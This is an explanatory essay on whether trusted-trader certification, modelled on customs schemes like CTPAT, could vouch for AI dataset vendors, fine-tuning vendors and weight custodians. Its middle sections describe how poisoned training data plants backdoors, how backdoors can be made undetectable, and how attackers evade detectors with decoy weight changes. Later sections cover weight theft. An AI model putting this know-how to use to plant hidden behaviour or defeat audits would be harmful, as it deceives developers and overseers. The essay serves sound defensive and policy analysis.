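# Certifying trusted suppliers of AI training data, fine-tuning and model weight storage

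## What is a trusted-trader scheme, and what would it certify in AI?

In a trusted-trader scheme, a customs authority certifies firms as low-risk and gives them lighter or faster border checks. Governments set up the best-known schemes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when they feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in ordinary freight. Opening every container was impractical, so customs authorities offered faster border crossings to firms that tightened their own security and let officials examine how they did it. This lets officers spend more of their inspections on firms they know little about.

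AI developers have a similar problem with their suppliers. They buy training data, pay other companies to adapt models, and store finished models on computers they do not own, but they can check only some of this themselves. A certificate for AI suppliers might save each developer from having to investigate every supplier itself. Its value would depend on what it certifies. In customs, the certificate covers a firm's security practices, not the contents of any particular container, and officers may still open the container.

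### How a firm joins CTPAT

The US scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), is run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It began in November 2001, and Congress wrote it into law five years later. According to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, CTPAT had almost 11,000 members by August 2025, nearly a third of them importers, and members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

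Joining is voluntary and, according to the trade wiki BorderConnect, free. Importers, carriers, customs brokers, freight forwarders, port operators and some foreign manufacturers can apply. Under the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, an applicant must have a history of moving cargo internationally, assess its own supply chain against CBP's criteria, and put the required measures in place. It then sends CBP a profile of its own security.

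CBP's minimum security criteria fall under twelve headings, and many concern written procedures. A member must control how it issues high-security container seals, screen prospective employees, put barriers around its cargo-handling areas, test its computer systems regularly, and investigate any security incident as soon as it learns of one. It must also vet its business partners, so the criteria also affect firms that never applied. Details vary by type of business. A sea carrier, for example, needs outside audits of its vessels' security on high-risk routes at least five times a year.

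CBP's specialists review the application and run a background check, which Congress wanted them to finish within 90 days where practicable. A firm that passes enters Tier 1 and becomes "certified", which is the lowest status in CTPAT and is based on documents. It moves to Tier 2, "validated", after a specialist has visited the firm and found that it meets the criteria. Congress set a target of one year from certification for that visit, which is to include foreign sites where appropriate, and required a repeat at least every four years. Tier 3, "exceeding", is for firms whose practices go beyond the minimum.

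CBP can reward members by lowering their shipments' risk scores, which officers use to choose cargo for inspection. Its Automated Targeting System produces each score by applying a set of rules to the arriving shipment. For Tier 1, Congress capped the reduction at 20 percent of the threshold above which a shipment counts as high-risk. If the threshold were 100, a shipment that would otherwise score 115 could drop to 95 and no longer be high-risk, but one that would score 130 could drop only to 110 and would still be high-risk. The statute sets no such cap for the higher tiers. A low score makes an examination less likely, but officers may still examine any shipment they think they need to, as GAO explains.

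A lower score means fewer inspections and delays for the trader. Members can also use faster lanes at land borders and seaports, consult a CBP specialist, and go to the front of the line when officers select their cargo for inspection. Tier 3 members may have their goods released faster even when the government has raised the threat level. CBP can withdraw benefits from a member that doesn't meet the requirements, and must suspend or expel one that knowingly gives false information during validation.

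Many other countries run similar schemes under the name Authorised Economic Operator (AEO). The model dates from 2005, when the World Customs Organization (WCO) adopted a common framework for supply-chain security. The EU launched its own AEO system in 2008, which grew from 512 certified traders to over 18,000 by 2022, according to Lieggi, Gomez and colleagues in *From Containers to Code* (2025). The EU grants one authorisation for simplified customs procedures, another for security and safety, and a third that combines them, so a firm can be an AEO without anyone having examined its security.

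Under mutual recognition, one customs authority accepts another's validation findings and gives benefits to the firms the other has certified. CBP had signed 19 such arrangements by July 2025. All were non-binding, and how far authorities can rely on them in practice is a separate question.

### What AI suppliers handle, and what can go wrong

The AI industry also has long supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to the companies that build applications. A supplier certificate would cover a small part of this network, the firms that supply a developer's data, fine-tune its models or store their weights.

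A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, which changes its weights.

A *dataset vendor* collects, writes or labels the examples that a developer trains on. Cen and colleagues give Scale AI and Mercor as examples. A *fine-tuning vendor* trains an existing model further for a customer. This vendor is often the company that made the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model's maker provides the model and computing power, while the customer provides specialised data and expertise. A *weight custodian* stores or runs another party's weights.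 Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure can do this.

| Supplier | Receives | Returns | Integrity failure | Confidentiality failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset vendor | A specification, sometimes raw material to label | Training examples | Poisoned examples | An outsider copies the examples or the specification |
| Fine-tuning vendor | A model, or an order to adapt its own, and the customer's data | A changed model, or access to one | A backdoor in the changed model | An outsider copies the model or the data |
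| Weight custodian | Finished weights | The same weights, or the model's answers | Altered weights | An outsider copies the weights |

One company can do several of these jobs, since cloud providers also train their own models. A certificate would therefore have to name both the firm and the activity it covers. CTPAT does something similar by tailoring its criteria to carriers, importers and other types of business.

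Data poisoning means planting training examples that make a model misbehave. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, describes two routes. An attacker can alter a dataset directly, or can put material on web pages that a crawler will later collect, in which case an honest vendor may deliver poisoned data without knowing it. Poisoned examples or a dishonest fine-tuning vendor can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Tampering can also happen at a custodian. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that loose permissions on models stored between stages of development could let an insider alter the weights.

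All of these are integrity failures, in which the customer receives something that somebody has altered. In a confidentiality failure, somebody else obtains a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both under information security, with the theft of weights and the sabotage of AI systems among its examples, but they leave very different evidence. After an integrity failure, the customer has the altered object and can search it for the fault, though this may be hard. After a theft of weights, the customer's own copy is unchanged and nothing is missing, unlike after a theft of goods from a container.

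When customs authorities built these schemes, they were mainly worried about integrity, that somebody would slip a weapon or drugs into a legitimate shipment. In AI, ordinary security tools protect confidentiality better than integrity. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) finds that established security practices would deal with many of the risks to AI data, including theft, but would deal poorly with poisoning and backdoors. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders away from a dataset but do nothing about harmful examples that were in it from the start. Sherman recommends that developers filter data and test models for these problems, and that they "Know Your Supplier" through checks modelled on those that banks make on their customers.

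Custodians also differ from fine-tuning vendors in how easily their work can be checked. A custodian should return exactly what it received, so a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, will expose any change. A fine-tuning vendor is hired to change the weights, so the fingerprint will differ afterwards whether or not the vendor made only the change the customer ordered.

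### The closest proposal: "Trusted Source" programmes for software

The fullest attempt to apply the trusted-trader model to digital goods concerns open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and which volunteers often maintain. Lieggi and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, propose voluntary "Trusted Source" programmes modelled on CTPAT.

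Three incidents show different ways that software supply chains can fail. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the system that built a network-monitoring product, and in 2020 the company's own updates carried their malware to roughly 18,000 customers. Log4j, a widely used logging component, had a serious flaw, and many organisations could not tell whether they were using it because it was buried deep inside other programs. In the XZ Utils case, a contributor to a compression tool found in nearly all Linux systems won the maintainers' trust, gained administrative access and planted a backdoor. Another developer noticed it in March 2024, just before it reached major Linux distributions.

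Under the proposal, a software project seeking the status would first check itself against a published framework for secure development. Lieggi and colleagues suggest using an existing one, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. An accredited auditor or a government body would then validate the self-assessment, as CBP does with traders. The programme would have tiers to give projects a reason to keep improving. To keep its place, a project would need a continuing process for managing security and vetting its contributors, and would update its software bill of materials, the list of components in a program, with every build or release. National authorities would run the programmes under international oversight, with mutual recognition between programmes.

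Software has no border queue to skip, so the rewards have to be different. The list includes protection from legal liability, simpler regulatory compliance, preference in government and corporate purchasing, lower premiums for cyber insurance, and threat intelligence from governments. Because many maintainers are volunteers, Lieggi and colleagues also want public grants to pay for security tools and to support vital projects. They concede that market rewards may have little pull on many open-source projects. There is another weakness here. CBP already controlled the inspections that it offered to reduce, whereas protection from liability generally needs a legislature and cheaper insurance needs willing insurers. (Whether AI suppliers would find the rewards worth having is yet another matter.)

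The case for copying CTPAT depends on whether it worked. Lieggi and colleagues attribute its success to a shared sense of urgency after 2001, rewards that mattered to importers, requirements that fitted existing operations, and regular audits. Under these requirements, a freight company might have to add fences and lighting, for instance, but not build a new warehouse. These factors explain well why so many firms joined and stayed. But a developer worried about poisoned data would want to know whether the scheme prevented incidents, and the factors are much weaker evidence of that.

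Lieggi and colleagues also acknowledge that the analogy with physical goods has limits. Unlike a packed crate, software changes constantly, and anyone can copy it around the world almost at once. An open-source program may come from contributors scattered across many countries rather than from a factory that an inspector can visit. A shipping manifest usually lists one layer of contents, but a program's components depend on other components, sometimes dozens of layers down, and the tools that list them can miss some. Even a complete list would not show that the components are safe. Lieggi and colleagues conclude that checking everything is close to impossible and that no single programme would suit every project.

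They add that certification would not solve every problem of misplaced trust. I think this understates the problem in the case of XZ Utils, where the attack depended on the attacker becoming trusted.

The proposal covers software projects, not AI suppliers, and its limits would apply to some parts of AI more than others. A dataset gathered from web pages or from thousands of annotators has no single place of origin, much like open-source code. A fine-tuned model can inherit faults from the model underneath it and from every dataset used to train either one, so its dependencies are nested, as they are in software. A stored file of weights is more like cargo than software in one respect, because it does not change unless somebody changes it.

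### Partial schemes for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed a full trusted-trader scheme for AI suppliers, with voluntary membership, tiered validation and lighter checks as the reward. Several existing schemes and proposals each cover part of it.

For dataset vendors, the nearest equivalent to a trusted-trader scheme is a Japanese plan for a Data Credit Guarantee Organization, which Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026) examine in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*. This body would verify who a data provider is, whether the delivered data match the original, what uses the licence allows, and what has happened to the data over time. Participating marketplaces would all accept the same evidence, so providers would not have to repeat the checks in each one. Mano and colleagues simulated such a market and found that checks before a sale were the only function that limited the spread of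 harm, since one fraudulent dataset can go to many buyers. Verified identities also mattered, because a cheat could otherwise return under a new name. The simulation was not calibrated with real data, so it indicates the direction of these effects but not their size. They also say that the body could certify that data are authentic but not that they are correct, so a dataset poisoned before the provider registered it could pass.

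For custodians, the closest parallel comes from export control. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. A data centre meets the security requirements up front, and American exporters then face a lighter licensing burden when they supply it. This closely resembles the customs arrangement, although its purpose is to control where advanced chips go. Under CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy checked in August 2026, a data centre can show either a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards or a "credible plan" to meet them. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which sells help with this kind of compliance, has asked the US government for a broader "Trusted Partner" certification in *American AI Exports Program* (2026). The certification would bring faster export licensing,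 and the recommended controls include protection of model weights.

US defence procurement covers more of the supply chain, but through mandatory rules. Congress has told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and the risks listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* include data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework is to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing programme for defence contractors, and would bind those that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, as Crowell & Moring explain in *CMMC for AI?*. Contractors would have to comply to sell to the department, whereas CTPAT members volunteer to save time. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification programme on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

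## Can an audit of a supplier reveal poisoned data or a tampered model?

An auditor visiting an AI supplier can check who has access to its systems, how it vets its staff and what records it keeps. These checks, which resemble a customs validation, can expose weaknesses that an intruder would use, but they seldom show whether somebody has already tampered with the data or the model. To find that out, the auditor has to test the data or the model directly. Tests on models improved in 2026, but they still miss some backdoors, and attackers who know how a test works can sometimes get around it.

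### Poisoning through a dataset vendor

A dataset vendor's material comes from many sources, and anyone who can add records at one of them can poison the dataset. To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes records that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour they want. A model trained on the dataset learns to link the two, but learns normal behaviour from the other records.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, reported evidence that success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model (Souly, Rando and colleagues,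 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

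The attack was meant to teach the model a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The same pattern held for a more worrying behaviour than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to agents, which are models that act through other software. Its backdoor makes the agent issue a hidden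 command without changing the answer the user reads, and success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

It is less clear how well such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs survive the safety training that developers usually apply before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues also note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages.

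### How many records would an auditor have to read?

An auditor could ask the supplier for a random sample and look for poisoned records. Suppose a dataset holds 10 million records and 250 of them are poisoned, or one in 40,000. The chance that a sample of 10,000 records is entirely clean is (39,999/40,000)^10,000, or about 78 percent, so the auditor has only a 22 percent chance of drawing even one poisoned record. To raise this to 95 percent, the auditor would need about 120,000 records. At a minute each, reading them would take one person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

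Poisoned records are harder to find in larger datasets. If 250 of them are still enough for the attacker, the auditor's sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset. A reviewer who recognises only one in ten of the poisoned records they see also needs a sample ten times as large.

| Records in the dataset, 250 of them poisoned | Poisoned records that the reviewer recognises | Chance that a sample of 10,000 exposes the poisoning | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
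|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | All | 22% | 120,000 |
| 10 million | One in ten | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
| 100 million | All | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
| 100 million | One in ten | 0.25% | 12 million |

How hard a poisoned record is to recognise depends on the attack. A page that breaks into random text is easy to notice. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, and some of the poisoned records it used would look harmless one at a time. In one attack, the trigger is the everyday abbreviation "pls", and the poisoned records label harmful requests as safe, which a reviewer could mistake for annotator error. Another attack has no inserted trigger. Its records are negative about one famous person whenever that person comes up, and any single record looks like an opinion.

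An auditor could use software to check every record instead of a sample, but would still have to know what to look for. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a trial of automated scanners on prompts written to poison a model that handles both text and images. The scanners missed nearly every trigger that consisted of an inserted word, but one, designed to detect gibberish, flagged 70 percent of the prompts in which the attacker had replaced letters with look-alike characters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every record.

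### Data that carry a trait without showing it

In some cases, a reviewer could read every record and find nothing wrong when another model wrote the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data with no apparent connection to that trait. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them picked up the preference.

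Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed only when the teacher and student were derived from the same base model. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance. Later work suggests that a shared base matters a lot but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 percent of the students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent of the students did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

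Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes fine-tuning cheaper. It also weakened or vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they retrained all the weights.

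A student model can also pick up a backdoor from its teacher, and this might harm a developer, unlike a fondness for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on this teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student responded in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and to none with male names. It had also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an ordinary text dataset leaves out. A variant with a different kind of teacher transferred the backdoor through the numbers alone, but it used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

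An auditor could more usefully ask which model wrote the numbers and whether the customer's model has the same base, since reading the numbers would not help here. A good provenance record could show both.

### What a fine-tuning vendor could hide

A fine-tuning vendor has more control than a dataset vendor because it runs the training and may hand over only the finished model. A dishonest vendor could mix poisoned examples into the customer's data, train on the mixture, and delete the additions before an auditor arrives. The auditor would then find a clean dataset and an orderly procedure.

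The customer could examine the model instead, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test would find the backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, say in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one.

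One theorem concerns a customer who can only submit inputs and see the results. The firm adds a mechanism that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the small details of an input contain a valid signature, the mechanism overrides the normal answer. Without the key, finding even one such input is computationally infeasible. The theorem holds for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on their existence. A customer who has the weights might still find the mechanism, because this construction does not disguise it.

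Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result that holds even if the customer has both the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer of these networks consists of random numbers that never change, and training only determines how to combine its outputs. The firm replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every hidden output, which reverses the decision. To distinguish the patterned numbers from truly random ones, the customer would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction for another type of single-layer network relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

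The single-layer result does not cover large language models, because they have many layers and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive such training. They also thought poisoned data alone would probably not produce a backdoor this well hidden, because statistical methods can detect traces of poisoning.

Even so, the result is a problem for audits of procedures, because the firm in the proof runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A vendor can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a program correctly, but a cryptographic proof would not rule out this backdoor unless the customer supplied the random numbers or could verify them. The vendor and the customer also need to agree on the program beforehand. That suits a vendor that only provides computing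 power, but many customers hire a fine-tuning vendor to work out how to do the training.

### What detectors found in 2026

The theorems show only that a vendor could hide some backdoors from any practical test. Most experiments plant backdoors through poisoned examples, which often leaves traces. Whether an auditor can find those traces depends a lot on what the auditor can access.

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. When each answer was fed back in as the next prompt, five of the models produced their trigger at least once, but in no more than 7 percent of attempts, and the sixth never did. An auditor who did not already know the trigger would still have to recognize it in the output.

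An auditor who has the weights can do much better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, many of which repeat training data. It then looks for recurring fragments and tests whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output unusually predictable. The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

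These are strong results, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the triggers were fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as only one part of a wider defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the memorisation approach on a different backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised examples.

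Hughes and colleagues ran a harder test, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings. That result overstates what an auditor could do, because the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list. In one model, 97 percent of random candidates also flipped the safety label, so the trigger's top rank meant little. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, but they conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor.

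An auditor can better check a fine-tuning vendor's work if the customer kept the original model for comparison. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights and a brief stating what the customer had ordered. The backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief allowed the redirection, the reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47, whereas a file fingerprint cannot distinguish changes the customer ordered from those it did not.

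The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Another method used less compute and did better. It ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the same reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. Apparently the backdoor slightly changed the token probabilities even when the trigger was absent. Bulut's main experiments used a model with only 270 million parameters.

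False alarms would also matter to a certifier. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a certifier applies Bulut's weight-reading method to 100,000 updates. At his error rates, it would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored updates, but also nearly 2,200 clean ones. Fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real, so the certifier would need a second, more expensive investigation before withdrawing a certificate.

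Haselhorst and colleagues also need a clean model for comparison, but it can come from a different model family. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. These prompts tend to be close to the trigger's subject. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter stood out. An auditor can therefore use the method to decide where to look, provided that the test prompts include something near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few such topics by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

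So far, these results mostly concern attackers who were not trying to evade the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that reads the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it scans and filled those layers with decoy changes. Random noise was enough as a decoy, and the backdoor still worked every time.

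Evading detection can also weaken a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues could not train backdoored models to evade their own detector without this happening. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original closely whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made answers negative mostly survived this in the smaller models, but the success rate of those that disabled refusals fell from about 39 percent to 9 percent. A clean result is therefore fair evidence that a model has no crude backdoor, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor at all if the vendor knows which test the auditor will run. All of these detection studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

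### What a review of premises, staff and procedures can catch

A security review is well suited to finding ways an intruder could get into a supplier's systems. The auditor can check whether former employees still have accounts, whether contractors can alter records after approval, and whether anyone reads the access logs. Common security audits such as SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service firm's controls, focus on these kinds of weaknesses. Fixing them makes it harder for an outsider to poison a dataset or replace a model's weights, and good logs may also reveal an earlier intrusion.

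A dishonest insider is much harder to catch. An employee whose job is to write or edit training examples leaves the same log entries whether the examples are clean or poisoned, and one person could plausibly write 250 records in a few days. Background checks can reveal past misconduct but not present intentions. Requiring a second person to approve every change would be a real obstacle, because the insider would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but that colleague would have the same trouble as an auditor in recognising a poisoned record.

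If the supplier itself is dishonest, its procedures offer little protection, because it produces the records the auditor reads. It could show the auditor one training set and use another. Testing the delivered model would then be more informative than a second audit.

A review can miss data that was poisoned before it reached the vendor, whether on a web page or by another company's model, even when everyone at the vendor is honest and careful. An auditor can check whether the vendor records the origin of each batch and filters what it receives. But a complete, signed record of a poisoned page's origin does not make the page safe, and a vendor with excellent security could still deliver the same poisoned batch to all its customers.

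## What would a certificate for holding model weights have to cover?

Checking a file's fingerprint can show whether a custodian has altered the weights, but no test of the file can show whether somebody has copied them. A certificate would therefore have to cover the defences around the weights at every site that holds a copy.

### Where the weights sit and who can reach them

During training, the weights change constantly and sit on machines that the developer controls closely. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, explains that once a model is finished, stable copies often move to another company's hardware and stay there while customers use the model. That company may be a cloud host or an inference provider, which runs models and sells access to their answers. Its administrators and data-centre staff can get close to the weights. Its other customers, who may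 be using neighbouring chips in the same building, can too if the barriers between customers fail.

A fine-tuning platform needs software that can read and rewrite the weights, and it may keep a separate version for each customer. Some developers also let a customer run the model on its own premises, in which case the main concern is the customer's staff. Copies can also remain inside the developer. In May 2025, a speaker in the talk *Security* said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own computers and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

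The country where the weights are held matters too. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that protecting weights is much harder where intelligence services use state power against firms in their own country. Even a host with good locks and careful staff may have to give its government access to the weights.

A certificate would have to list the sites that hold the weights and the subcontractors that can access them at each site, because one badly protected copy can make the protection of all the others useless. Naming only the company would give little assurance if it used six data centres.

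### Why weight theft differs from cargo theft

A theft of weights can go unnoticed for a long time because the thief leaves the original in place. According to RAND, most intrusions by groups that specialise in long, quiet operations go undiscovered for years. The police may recover stolen cargo, but nobody can recall a file of weights once a thief has passed it on.

Using a stolen copy also costs much less than developing the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief needs suitable chips and some knowledge of the model's design to run a stolen copy, and can ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

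A custodian's clean record is also hard to interpret because a theft may have gone undetected. A customs officer who doubts a certified trader can inspect its next container, but a certifier who doubts a custodian has nothing comparable to inspect.

Some early leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. In 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that "Miqu", a model circulating online, was a leaked version of one of its own, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. An auditor could have inspected either developer's data centres and found nothing wrong, because it was the recipients who needed checking. This is an argument for certifying custodians, though certifying an organisation would not have ensured that every employee was trustworthy.

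Few later cases are public, but in October 2026 intruders at the inference provider Fireworks AI reached incomplete weights belonging to customers, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Thefts can easily go unnoticed, so the small number of public cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

### RAND's five security levels

A certificate also has to specify which attackers the custodian can keep out. RAND's report sets five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They estimated which attackers could use each method and chose defences to match.

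| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of weights; a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few storage sites; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
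| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or specialised tamperproof devices; eight independent layers |

An independent layer should hold even if every other layer fails. Defending against states takes more of these layers because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

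RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a certifier could not simply use them as a checklist. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A certificate for SL2 could therefore rest on a near-consensus among professionals, but one for SL5 would depend much more on judgement.

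The upper levels also rule out most ordinary hosting. At SL3, weights must sit on machines that no other organisation shares, and no third-party service may have access to them. An inference provider that runs many customers' models on shared chips would therefore fail. RAND does allow cloud storage at this level, so presumably a cloud company may supply the machines if it can't read what is on them. At SL4, RAND doubted that any standard cloud service would qualify, and wanted at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

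### Where developers stand, and the work on SL5

Public estimates of developers' security come mostly from outsiders, and the ones cited here are not audit results. In 2025, the commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. By 2026, the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3.

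In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. ASL-3 is a level in the company's safety policy and differs from RAND's SL3. As quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, the policy covers criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. Critics objected that many attackers can hack an insider and use that person's access, which would make the exclusion larger than it looks.

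All these judgements concern developers, but a custodian certificate would mostly apply to hosts, for which comparable public estimates are harder to find. A host would also need more than an average level of security, because if it holds weights for ten developers, attackers will match their effort to the most valuable model it stores.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with what was then available. Since then the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from leading developers, has been working to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft puts the whole system on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside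 a single building and running only tested and signed software.

Much of this work has to start years ahead, because a company can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or security features to a finished chip. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

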